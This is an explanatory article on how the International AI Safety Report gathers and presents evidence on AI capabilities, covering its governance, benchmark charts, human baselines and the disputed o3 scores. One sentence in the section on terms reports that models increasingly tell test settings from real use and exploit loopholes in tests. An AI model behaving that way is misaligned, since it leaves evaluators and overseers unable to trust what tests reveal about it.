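# How the International AI Safety Report Summarises Evidence on AI Capabilities

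## What the International AI Safety Report is and how it gathers evidence

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they carry and how people might manage them. Its main audience is governments. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs it, and around a hundred experts contribute to each full edition. They assess and summarise existing research and don't run new experiments for the report. Its claims about AI capabilities therefore depend on both the underlying studies and the experts' judgement in choosing them.

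### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

The report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries attending, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned the work, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, houses the secretariat, according to the press release for the latest edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). Seventy-five experts produced the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul.

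The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a third summit, in Paris. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts and organises the evidence around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to mitigate those risks. The order matters because the answers about risk depend on the answer about capabilities.

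That edition was out of date before it was published. The writers finished work on 5 December 2024. Within weeks, OpenAI announced early test results in which its o3 model beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers of the risk assessments to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended.

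The team introduced key updates, which are short reports published between full editions. In the foreword to the first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explain that important changes can happen within months, sometimes weeks, and a yearly publication cannot keep pace. The team made the same case in an opinion piece, saying the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", a phrase repeated in *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview from the 2026 launch. The First Key Update, published on 15 October 2025, covers capabilities and their implications for several risks. In the Second Key Update, published on 25 November 2025, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covers technical safeguards and risk management and leaves capabilities to the earlier update.

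The second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. More than 100 experts took part. It narrows the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. It keeps the chapters on current and future capabilities.

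No later edition or key update seems to have come out by early October 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page for the *Second key update* (2025), revised in June 2026, still gives the total as two updates. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that a separate body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, and its report is easy to mistake for a new edition. The General Assembly created the panel by resolution in 2025 and, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, later appointed its 40 members, who will report every year on AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Bengio gives the existence of this wider panel as one reason for narrowing the 2026 edition.

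### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

The roughly one hundred experts who contributed to the report had different roles. A team of just over 30 wrote the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Senior Advisers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international bodies. The Senior Advisers hold differing views on AI. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of inflated claims about the technology.

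The writers consider all these comments and adopt them "where appropriate", according to Bengio and colleagues. They have full discretion over the content under the Chair's leadership, and the Chair is ultimately responsible for it. On that description, a government's nominee can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. The panel's role also seems to have shrunk, at least on paper. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanks the panel for helping to shape the scope at the start and for commenting on the full draft, whereas the First Key Update and the 2026 edition both state that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The contributors may still disagree among themselves, and the interim report reserves a section for differing views.

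The report's independence from AI companies is harder to judge. The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products are the main subject of the capability chapters. OpenAI is absent from the corresponding list in the January 2025 edition, and the interim report's acknowledgements mention no feedback from AI companies. There is good reason to consult these companies, since they know things about their systems that outsiders cannot check, but they also have an interest in how governments see those systems. Like the panel, they can comment, but the writers decide. The acknowledgements give only the reviewers' names, so readers cannot tell from them what any company asked to change.

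The United States was on the panel from the start, represented by Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce on the lists for the interim report and the January 2025 report. The 2026 list has no US member. Every other country from 2024 is still there, which leaves 29. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give the same figure in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on the Chair's website. The edition itself refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations". That is correct, because the EU, the UN and the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) bring the total to 32, but readers could easily miss that a country is no longer listed.

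Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions of the edition but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and it was unclear at the time whether the US government disliked the content or was withdrawing from international agreements in general, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Its absence mostly reduces the report's political weight. Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other American universities are still among the writers, and the evidence on capabilities comes from the same studies regardless of who endorses the report.

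No edition of the report recommends policies. Bengio's interim report gives the fullest explanation, which is that policymakers must themselves choose how to balance the opportunities of AI against its risks, and judge how much caution to show where a risk remains ambiguous. Scientists can report how often a system solves a programming task, but how much risk a country should accept is a question about values, which governments often have to answer before the evidence is conclusive. Avoiding recommendations probably also makes it easier for countries to take part. China, the European Union, India and the United Kingdom regulate AI differently, and it is hard to imagine all of them nominating experts to a panel that recommended one approach.

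### Which sources the writers accept

The interim report sets out six marks of a high-quality source:

- It makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages thoroughly with the existing literature and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections to its claims in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of them critically.
- It states the limitations of its methods.
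- It has been influential in the scientific community.

These criteria work better as a guide than as a filter. The interim report says that high quality "includes" them, but it gives no rule for how many a source must meet. They can also conflict. For example, a three-week-old paper may be the only evidence on a new model, but it is too recent to have influenced anyone.

Peer review, the checking of a paper by other scientists before a journal or conference accepts it, is not among the six. The writers acknowledge that some of their sources have not gone through it, because the field moves too fast. This disclosure matters most for capabilities, because test scores for a new model tend to appear first in the developer's own announcement, and months can pass before anyone outside the company repeats the test. Later publications continued to use such material. For example, Bengio's note on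 o3 in January 2025 rests on results that OpenAI had announced for a model it had not yet released.

The interim report flags one kind of dependence by putting an asterisk next to the reference numbers of sources that an AI company published or that company staff mostly wrote. The later First Key Update does the same. It puts an asterisk on the sources for scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 very difficult questions from over 100 subjects, but not on the sources for its figures on the length of task that AI can finish.

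The asterisk marks where a source comes from, whatever the source concludes. Sometimes it should also warn readers that a source may be too favourable to AI models, but the same update puts an asterisk on a study in which reasoning models failed at problems above a certain complexity. The asterisk does not cover less obvious ties, such as a university team's dependence on a company for access to its model.

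### The terms the evidence depends on

All the editions concern **general-purpose AI**. Bengio's interim report defines an AI model as general-purpose if it can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. A model is the mathematical core of an AI system, and the system is the product built around it. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app that ran on it is a system. The tasks can all be in one field, so a model that handles many different tasks in structural biology qualifies, but one that only screens job applications does not. The term is much less demanding than "artificial general intelligence", a name for a possible future AI that would equal or surpass people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

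Most of the evidence on what these systems can do comes from **benchmarks**. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. For example, a very easy item might ask, "Which planet has the shortest year? (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars, (D) Jupiter." The system earns one point for the correct answer, B, and nothing for any other reply. Its benchmark score is the share of items it gets right.

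A score on a multiple-choice benchmark can overstate what a system knows, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions with four options each, and a system gets 150 right, for a score of 75%. Blind guessing would earn about 25%. If the system knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Setting that equal to 0.75 gives *k* = 2/3, so on this assumption the system knew about 133 answers and guessed another 17 correctly. Benchmarks that ask for a written answer or a working program mostly avoid this problem, but they need a more elaborate way of deciding what counts as correct.

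A test score records how a system behaved, and researchers have to infer its **capabilities**, meaning what it can do, from behaviour across many tests. The interim report describes most testing as spot checks, which often overestimate or underestimate capabilities because a system may act differently in other circumstances, with other users or after adjustments to its components. A score can be misleadingly high if the questions were in the model's training data, or misleadingly low if the model had the knowledge but failed because of the wording. By 2026 the report also warned that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In general, a genuine success shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes, while a failure shows only that it did not do it under those conditions.

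Those conditions are part of **elicitation**, the use of prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing power to draw out a system's best performance. The effect can be large. For example, if a model solves a certain problem on 20% of its attempts, and it gets ten independent attempts with a checker that recognises a correct solution, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Which figure is relevant depends on whether real users could also try ten times and recognise the right answer. Bengio's first full report includes a chart of model scores over time, with a caution that some of the newer models, including o3, benefited from better scaffolding (software that guides a model through a task and connects it to tools) and from more computation during the test.

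Much of that extra computation belongs to **reasoning models**. Earlier models answered straight away by predicting the most likely continuation of the text before them. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The First Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, explains that developers build these models largely through reinforcement learning after the initial training. The model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct solutions, which strengthens the approaches that led to them. The update uses "reasoning" and "think" as labels for observable changes in how the models process information, not to suggest consciousness or human-like thought.

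**Inference-time compute** is the computing power a model uses to answer a question, as distinct from the power used to train it. With more of it, a model can write longer chains of reasoning and compare several approaches before choosing one. Accuracy on hard problems tends to rise, and so does the price of each answer. Differences in inference-time compute also make results harder to compare across editions of the report. If a 2023 model gave one quick reply and a 2025 model worked through pages of steps, the gap between their scores reflects both the compute used for each answer and the difference between the models.

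## The chart of AI scores against human performance

A chart in Bengio's interim report plots the benchmark scores of AI models from 1998 to 2024 against one black line for human performance. By 2024, many of the models are above the line. The chart accompanies a claim that AI has reached or passed the average human level on some tests of vision, speech and language. The line represents different people on different tests, and a model's score depends heavily on how researchers tested it, so the chart needs careful reading.

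The benchmarks in the chart have little in common:

- **MNIST** tests whether a system can read handwritten digits.
- **ImageNet** asks it to name the object in a photograph.
- **Switchboard** asks it to transcribe telephone conversations.
- **SQuAD** has questions about a short passage of text. The chart uses two versions.
- **GLUE** bundles several language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.
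- **MMLU** has multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law.
- **BIG-Bench** is a large collection of varied tasks for language models.
- **GPQA** has multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.
- **MATH** has mathematics problems, which run from primary school level to the standard of international competitions.

The systems on the chart differ as much as the tests. The programs that read MNIST digits in the 1990s could do nothing else, while GPT-4 can attempt almost everything on the list. The interim report's caption labels them all "AI models". Bengio published an updated version in January 2025 with a caption noting that some of the earlier results came from models that were not general-purpose. The chart therefore shows progress across AI research as a whole, and its early results provide little evidence about general-purpose AI.

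### Putting unlike tests on one axis

An ImageNet score usually counts photographs that the system labelled correctly. A Switchboard score usually counts words that it got wrong, so a lower number is better. To draw both against the same human line, someone has to convert them to a common scale. Neither version's caption states the conversion, but a common one is

*p* = (*s* − *a*) / (*h* − *a*)

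Here *s* is the system's score, *a* is the score of the first system on that benchmark, and *h* is the human score. *p* is 0 for the first system and 1 for a system that matches the human score. Suppose the first system on a photograph test got 60% right, people get 95%, and a new system gets 88%. Then *p* = (88 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 0.8. Suppose also that the first system on a speech test got 20% of the words wrong, people get 5% wrong, and a new system gets 8% wrong. Then *p* = (8 − 20)/(5 − 20) = 0.8, so the two new systems would appear at the same height on the chart.

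A position of 0.8 on reading digits is a much smaller achievement than 0.8 on graduate chemistry, although both appear at the same height on the chart. The same gain in points can also look large or small, depending on where the first system started. If a test starts at 80% and people score 95%, a gain of five points covers a third of the distance to the human score. If it starts at 5% and people score 90%, five points cover one seventeenth. A steep curve may therefore mean only that the first system was already close to the human score.

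How far a system can score above the human line also varies by test. A perfect system reaches 1.33 on the test where people score 95%, but 3.17 on a test where AI starts at 5% and people score 35%. A system can therefore be "far above human level" on this scale only on tests where the people chosen for comparison did badly.

### One model on both sides of the line

Results on the MATH benchmark show how much the comparison with humans depends on which person is chosen. Bengio's January 2025 report says general-purpose systems scored around 5% when the benchmark came out in 2021. According to the interim report, GPT-4 reached 42.5% two years later. Other researchers then raised the score to 84.3% by letting GPT-4 write and run code and use that code to check its answers. The interim report describes this as "close to the score obtained by expert human testers", but doesn't give the experts'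 score or say how many there were.

In the January 2025 report, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 94.8%, which the report describes as matching an expert, "in this case, a gold medallist" at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The report doesn't give the medallist's score either. If both editions refer to the same person, a score of about 90% would fit both descriptions, with GPT-4 a few points below and o1 a few points above.

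Suppose, then, that the medallist scores 90%, and that a student with no competition training scores 35%. Both figures are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic. With a starting score of 5%, the formula gives these positions:

| Result on MATH | Score | Position if the human is the student | Position if the human is the medallist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First systems, 2021 | about 5% | 0 | 0 |
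| GPT-4, earlier result | 42.5% | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 with code and self-checking | 84.3% | 2.64 | 0.93 |
| o1 | 94.8% | 2.99 | 1.06 |

On the same questions, GPT-4's first result was higher than the student's score but less than half the medallist's, which only o1 exceeds. Whether GPT-4 had "passed humans at mathematics" therefore depends on which person it is compared with.

The two GPT-4 rows also show the effect of elicitation. The score nearly doubled without a new generation of model, although OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 somewhat between the two tests. The gap between GPT-4 and a medallist who scored 90% shrank from 47.5 points to 5.7. A chart with a single point for GPT-4 can show only one of the two scores, and readers need to know which.

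People's scores also depend on their working conditions. A mathematician with a computer and a free afternoon will probably solve more problems than one with a pencil and an hour. Bengio and colleagues cite a benchmark of AI research engineering on which AI agents did better than people on two-hour tasks but worse than people on eight-hour tasks.

### Whose performance the line represents

The interim report describes the human line inconsistently. Its paragraph on MATH begins with the fact that models in 2020 performed substantially worse than "average human test subjects" on many benchmarks, and ends with the expert testers. By January 2025, the caption refers to "human subjects who are often experts". An average person and an expert are very different standards, especially in graduate science, where most people would do little better than guess. One line can represent both only because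 the rescaling sets each to 1.

Bengio's interim report warns that measures of human performance are often unreliable, but the warning appears in a chapter on methods about ten pages after the chart, and the chart's caption doesn't repeat it. The report's example is ImageNet, one of the tests in the chart, whose human baseline comes from a single graduate student's answers. A model that crosses the human line on ImageNet has beaten one person at labelling photographs, which is a much narrower finding than a reader would take from the chart.

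One person's score is an uncertain baseline. If someone answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, so a 95% range runs from roughly 84% to 96%. If the medallist's result on MATH came from a sample of that size, the range would include both GPT-4's 84.3% and o1's 94.8%. This range accounts only for luck with the questions. Another medallist might score quite differently, and nobody can estimate that variation from one person's score.

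The correct answers can be uncertain as well. The interim report points out that the people who label test data often disagree meaningfully because they differ in culture, values or expertise. This matters little for arithmetic but much more for tasks like judging whether a comment is offensive. A system can then lose marks for agreeing with one reasonable group over another.

Even when human performance is measured well, the same score may mean something different for a person and a machine. When a student does well in an exam, examiners infer that the student can also handle related questions, because people usually can. AI models can fail on related questions in unexpected ways. In an experiment that the interim report cites, a model whose training data included the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" could not automatically answer who the ninth Chancellor was. A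 chart of accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a system can handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

The interim report places more trust in comparisons between AI and people when studies recruit a diverse group to supply the answers, accept more than one answer where people reasonably disagree, and take account of the conditions behind a claim about human performance. It doesn't conclude that researchers should stop making such comparisons.

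### How the charts changed between editions

The January 2025 report included an updated chart of AI scores against human performance. It also introduced charts with fewer tests and shorter periods, and later publications used only charts of that kind, without the human line.

| Publication | Benchmarks in the chart | Source of the scores | Human comparison in the title or caption |
|---|---|---|---|
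| Interim report, May 2024 | MNIST, ImageNet, Switchboard, SQuAD, GLUE, MMLU, BIG-Bench, GPQA, MATH | Research papers | Yes |
| January 2025, long-run chart | Mostly the same | Research papers and company documents | Yes |
| January 2025, science chart | GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA | Epoch AI | Yes, experts with a PhD |
| January 2025, Chair's note | FrontierMath, ARC-AGI, AIME 2024 and SWE-bench, among others | OpenAI, Anthropic, Epoch AI and test designers | No |
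| First Key Update, October 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | Scale AI | No |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI | No |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, MATH, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | No |

The main chart of February 2026 keeps only two of the nine benchmarks in the interim chart, MATH and GPQA, and uses only the Diamond subset of GPQA. It drops the tests of vision and speech and adds SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The period covered falls from 26 years to 31 months, from April 2023, around the release of GPT-4, to November 2025. The chart now covers chatbots and their successors rather than AI in general.

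The sources also changed. For the older tests, the interim report used scores collected in a 2021 paper by Douwe Kiela and colleagues. For MMLU, BIG-Bench and GPQA, it used the papers that introduced those benchmarks. The January 2025 version added company documents on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so the scores for its newest models probably came from the companies that sell them.

By 2026 most of the scores in the chart came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Using one main source should make the scores easier to compare, but a mistake at Epoch could affect most of the chart. Epoch isn't entirely separate from the report, since its researcher Anson Ho was in the writing group for both full editions.

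None of the captions in the table gives a margin of error for the scores. By contrast, the interim report says the estimates in its chart of the computing power used in training should be accurate within a factor of two, or a factor of five for recent models with undisclosed details. For benchmark scores, the cautions are in words. The interim report says, for example, that some benchmarks contain too few questions to support statistical claims about a model. A shaded band around each curve would show this uncertainty more directly, especially where two models are close together.

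Bengio and colleagues still compare AI with humans in their text, writing that general-purpose systems perform "at or above the level of human experts on standardised evaluations" in a growing range of subjects. They refer readers to the February 2026 chart, whose caption gives the four tests, the dates and the source, but no human score. Leaving out the human line avoids the problems of the interim chart but makes the claim harder to check.

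Two other charts in the same edition handle the older problems better. One shows how a single model's scores in mathematics and science rise as researchers let it use more inference-time compute, so the chart measures the effect of elicitation. The other tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time skilled people need. Because human time is the unit of measurement, the report doesn't have to claim that a system has "passed" anyone.

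### Saturation and the trend a reader sees

A benchmark is **saturated** when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. Suppose two models correctly answer 480 and 490 questions on a 500-question test. The second makes half as many mistakes, which could matter a lot to a user, but on the chart they are only two points apart, at 96% and 98%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so luck with the questions could plausibly explain the gap.

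Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If ten of the 500 official answers are wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time will score 98%. A model that scores higher has probably learned or guessed some of the wrong answers.

Researchers respond by building harder tests, and the International AI Safety Report replaces the old ones in its chart. This is sensible, since a chart in which every recent model scores 98% would be useless, but it also affects the trend that readers see. Designers of a hard new benchmark tend to select questions that current models get wrong, so the first scores are low and have plenty of room to rise. Once the curve flattens near the top, the report tends to drop the benchmark. Readers of each new edition therefore see steep climbs and hardly any plateaus, and would see something similar even if progress were much slower.

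Replacing a benchmark can also make AI look weaker than before. The February 2026 report says that leading models score over 90% on MMLU. Bengio's First Key Update, published four months earlier, says that the best models could answer about 26% of Humanity's Last Exam. Both figures are correct and concern academic questions, but a minister might conclude from the MMLU score alone that AI had mastered university subjects, or from the other score alone that it usually failed at them.

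MATH has stayed in the charts even though it is close to saturation. o1 scored 94.8%, so later models could improve on it by at most 5.2 points. MATH is still useful in the February 2026 chart because it clearly shows the jump that came with reasoning models. To see progress after that jump, readers have to look at FrontierMath, where models still had room to improve.

According to the January 2025 caption of the long-run chart, models went from poor performance to beating people within a short period on some recent benchmarks. Some of that speed surely reflects faster progress. But when MNIST appeared in 1998, researchers were still working out how to train such systems, while large language models already existed when a 2021 test came out. Developers now also routinely run each new model on all the prominent benchmarks. Comparing the steepness of the 1998 and 2021 curves doesn't show how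 much each of these causes contributed.

### What the charts leave out

None of these charts includes a robot test, but all three full-length reports, including the interim one, state in their text that general-purpose AI cannot do useful household work. Bengio and colleagues describe some progress by February 2026. Systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics could follow an instruction like "clean the kitchen" by carrying out a series of steps in an unfamiliar but controlled room, but they still did badly with unusually shaped objects and unexpected events.

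The omission is probably due in part to the difficulty of running physical tests. A laboratory can put thousands of written questions to a model overnight, but a kitchen test needs a robot, a kitchen and someone to reset the kitchen between trials. The January 2025 report describes a similar obstacle in training, because collecting data on actions generally requires running physical robots. Charts built from tests that are easy to run will tend to show AI at its best, since developers can also easily train models on tasks of that kind.

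The First Key Update notes that most evaluations use only English and may overestimate what systems can do in other languages. The February 2026 report cites an evaluation across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse in languages with non-Latin scripts and in those with little digital material. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

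An average can hide even a difference that large. If nine out of ten questions on a benchmark were about the United States and the rest about Ethiopia, the models would score 72.3% overall. With equal numbers of questions about each country, the same models would score 45.5%, and an Ethiopian official would learn little from either figure.

The chart tracks the best scores, so it also doesn't show falling prices, which may determine whether a school or a fraudster can afford to use the technology. According to Bengio's January 2025 report, generating a million words with GPT-3 cost about $25 in 2022. A year later, the smallest Llama 2 model did it for almost $1, with the same score of around 44% on MMLU. The report shows this drop in a separate chart.

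### The case for using them

The charts therefore need careful reading, but policymakers have no obviously better summary. The January 2025 report lists the lack of a comprehensive and up-to-date index of AI capabilities as a gap in the evidence, and the February 2026 report adds that there is no widely accepted way of classifying capabilities. The main alternative is often a set of examples that a developer has picked. The interim report notes that curated examples helped to introduce GPT-4 and that early research on image generators often relied on a handful of sample pictures. Benchmarks at least test every model on the same questions and score the answers by the same rule.

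The trend in AI scores on a single benchmark is more reliable than the comparison with human performance. Once *a* and *h* are fixed, the formula only shifts and stretches the scores, so it cannot change which model did better or the relative size of the gains. On MATH, GPT-4's first result covered about 42% of the distance between the systems of 2021 and o1, whether the human baseline is the student or the medallist. A poor choice of baseline can therefore undermine the claim that AI has overtaken people at mathematics, but not the evidence that AI scores rose from 5% to 94.8%. That rise is far too large to be explained by luck with the questions, though elicitation contributed to it.

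Human scores are still useful for comparison. Few readers outside the field can tell whether 42.5% on MATH is good or bad, and the interim report calls comparison with human performance critical to an intuitive understanding of the scores. Most of the trouble comes from leaving out who the people were and how they worked. The First Key Update does better by identifying the people as experts when it reports results on Video-MMMU, a benchmark of questions about videos. The best model reached about 65%, and human experts averaged 74%. Readers could also judge how much the nine-point gap means if they knew how many experts took part, how much time they had and what tools they could use.

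## Mathematics and abstract puzzles: the o3 results and what followed

Bengio wrote a two-page note at the front of the January 2025 report about o3, which OpenAI had announced on 20 December 2024. He writes that o3 beat every earlier model and many, but not all, human experts on some of the field's hardest tests. He calls its result on one test of abstract reasoning a breakthrough that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought was out of reach. He adds that there was no public information about how o3 would do at real work, especially open-ended tasks.

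The note's scores appear only as points on a chart of several benchmarks, so readers who want figures have to estimate them by eye or look up the sources. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, OpenAI showed scores of 96.7% for o3 and 83.3% for its predecessor o1, according to live notes by the programmer Simon Willison. The competition has two papers of 15 questions each, so o3 missed one question out of 30 and o1 missed five.

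Bengio takes the o3 results as evidence that progress may stay fast or even speed up, and as a sign that extra inference-time compute may overcome some earlier limitations of AI. He also points to R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, as evidence that researchers were already bringing down the cost of using that compute. On risk, he says there is no information to confirm or rule out major new dangers. He left the key findings as written, but three of them carry a footnote that refers readers to the note. These findings cover how fast capabilities have grown, how fast they might grow next, and the difficulty of making policy before the evidence is available.

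### ARC-AGI and the cost of o3's score

The abstract reasoning test in the note is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019. It tests whether a system can work out a rule that it hasn't met before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in a pair follows from the first by some unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Here is an invented example, in which letters stand for colours and dots for empty squares:

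```
  Example 1              Example 2              Test

R . .     . . .        . G .     . . .        . B .     ? ? ?
. . B  →  . . .        G . .  →  . . .        Y . .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     R . B        . . .     G G .        . . .     ? ? ?
```

The coloured squares fall to the bottom of their columns, so the bottom row of the answer is Y, B and an empty square. Real puzzles use larger grids and less obvious rules, but they need no specialist knowledge, and people find most of them easy. Language models did poorly on them. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post by the non-profit that runs the test.

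OpenAI let ARC Prize test o3 before its release. The testers used 100 unpublished puzzles and, at OpenAI's direction, ran the model at two levels of computing power:

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Text generated, in tokens (pieces of words) | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
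| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Dividing tokens by attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both columns, so the extra computing power went into more attempts, not longer ones. With about 170 times as much text, o3 solved roughly 12 more puzzles, or about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling. This fits two studies that Bengio describes elsewhere in the January report, which found that capabilities rise roughly with the logarithm of inference-time compute. At the prices in the table, each additional solved puzzle cost around $38,000, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

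The dollar figures are only a rough guide, because OpenAI never sold this version of the model. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize first estimated the cost of the higher setting at about $3,000 per puzzle, then raised the estimate to around $30,000. The current figure uses the price of a later product, o3-pro. The amount of text is better established. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, calculated that the 1,024 attempts at each puzzle came to about 43 million words, which he compared to the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*.

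Two other facts are relevant to the word "breakthrough", and Bengio's note mentions neither. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for training. This was legitimate, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and couldn't tell how much it had helped. Also, a large combination of programs from a public competition, each needing little computing power, could by then score 81% on a separate hidden set of puzzles. Computers could therefore already solve most puzzles of this kind, but it was new for a general-purpose model to do so.

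Chollet still considered the advance real. In his view, nobody could have reached these scores by giving GPT-4 more computing power, and o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks in a way that earlier language models couldn't. He also pointed out that o3 failed on some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score under 30% on a harder version of the test then in preparation.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public, and ARC Prize tested it again. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles, but ARC Prize declined to treat this as a score because the model tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first.

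OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 was a different model from the one in the December test. The public version had less computing power available, OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products, and it had no direct training on the puzzles. An official who read the January report and then bought access to o3 would have got a system that solved about half the puzzles at its medium setting, well below both December scores.

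### FrontierMath and OpenAI's 25%

The second test with a gap of this kind is FrontierMath, which Epoch AI created. According to Epoch AI, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can write and run short Python programs while it works. It submits a final answer of a stated type, such as a number, which Epoch can compare with the correct one without anyone having to read a proof.

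At the December livestream, Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, said that every other available model scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch tested the released model the following April and got about 10%.

Luck with the questions is unlikely to explain the 15-point difference. If both tests used around 300 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test, but Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better scaffolding or more computing power. The model and the set of problems had also changed between December and April. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each of these contributed.

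Chen compared o3 at generous settings with other companies' models, which had probably used far less computing power. This made o3's lead look larger than it would have been in a test under equal conditions. His statement wasn't false, since he mentioned the settings.

OpenAI's relationship to the test made the score harder to trust. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see them and their solutions. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was involved.

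OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. There is no evidence that it broke the agreement, and a score of 25% would be surprisingly low if it had trained on the solutions. But a company that knows what the problems look like can still gain an advantage without training on them, by choosing tools and settings that suit them.

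### What to do with a developer's claim

Bengio was right to include o3, even though nobody outside OpenAI could use it. Without it, governments would have gone to the Paris summit in February 2025 with a report that ended at o1, weeks after the most important result of the winter. His main inference, that progress might stay fast or accelerate, has held up better than o3's scores did as a description of the product.

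Bengio discloses in the note where the results came from and what extra help some models had. But the chart shows the ARC-AGI and FrontierMath scores in the same way, even though ARC Prize ran the first test itself and OpenAI ran the second on problems it owned. A short table would have let readers tell them apart by listing who ran each test, whether the developer had seen the questions or trained on similar ones, and how many attempts the model had. ARC Prize had already published most of this information for its own test in December.

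A score achieved under generous conditions also measures something different from a score for the released product. It is closer to an upper limit on what the technology can do for someone with a large budget, which is relevant to a government worried about a hostile state, and it can give early notice of what will be cheap in a year or two. The released product's score is closer to what a hospital or a small business would get. A report on capabilities needs both, but in January 2025 only the score under generous conditions existed.

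Waiting for independent tests also has a drawback, since they can arrive too late to include. Epoch's result came four months after OpenAI's announcement and nearly three months after the report was published. The First Key Update had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its press release, Kyodo News PR Wire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, acknowledges that the best score on a set of software problems had risen from over 60% to over 70% by the time the update came out.

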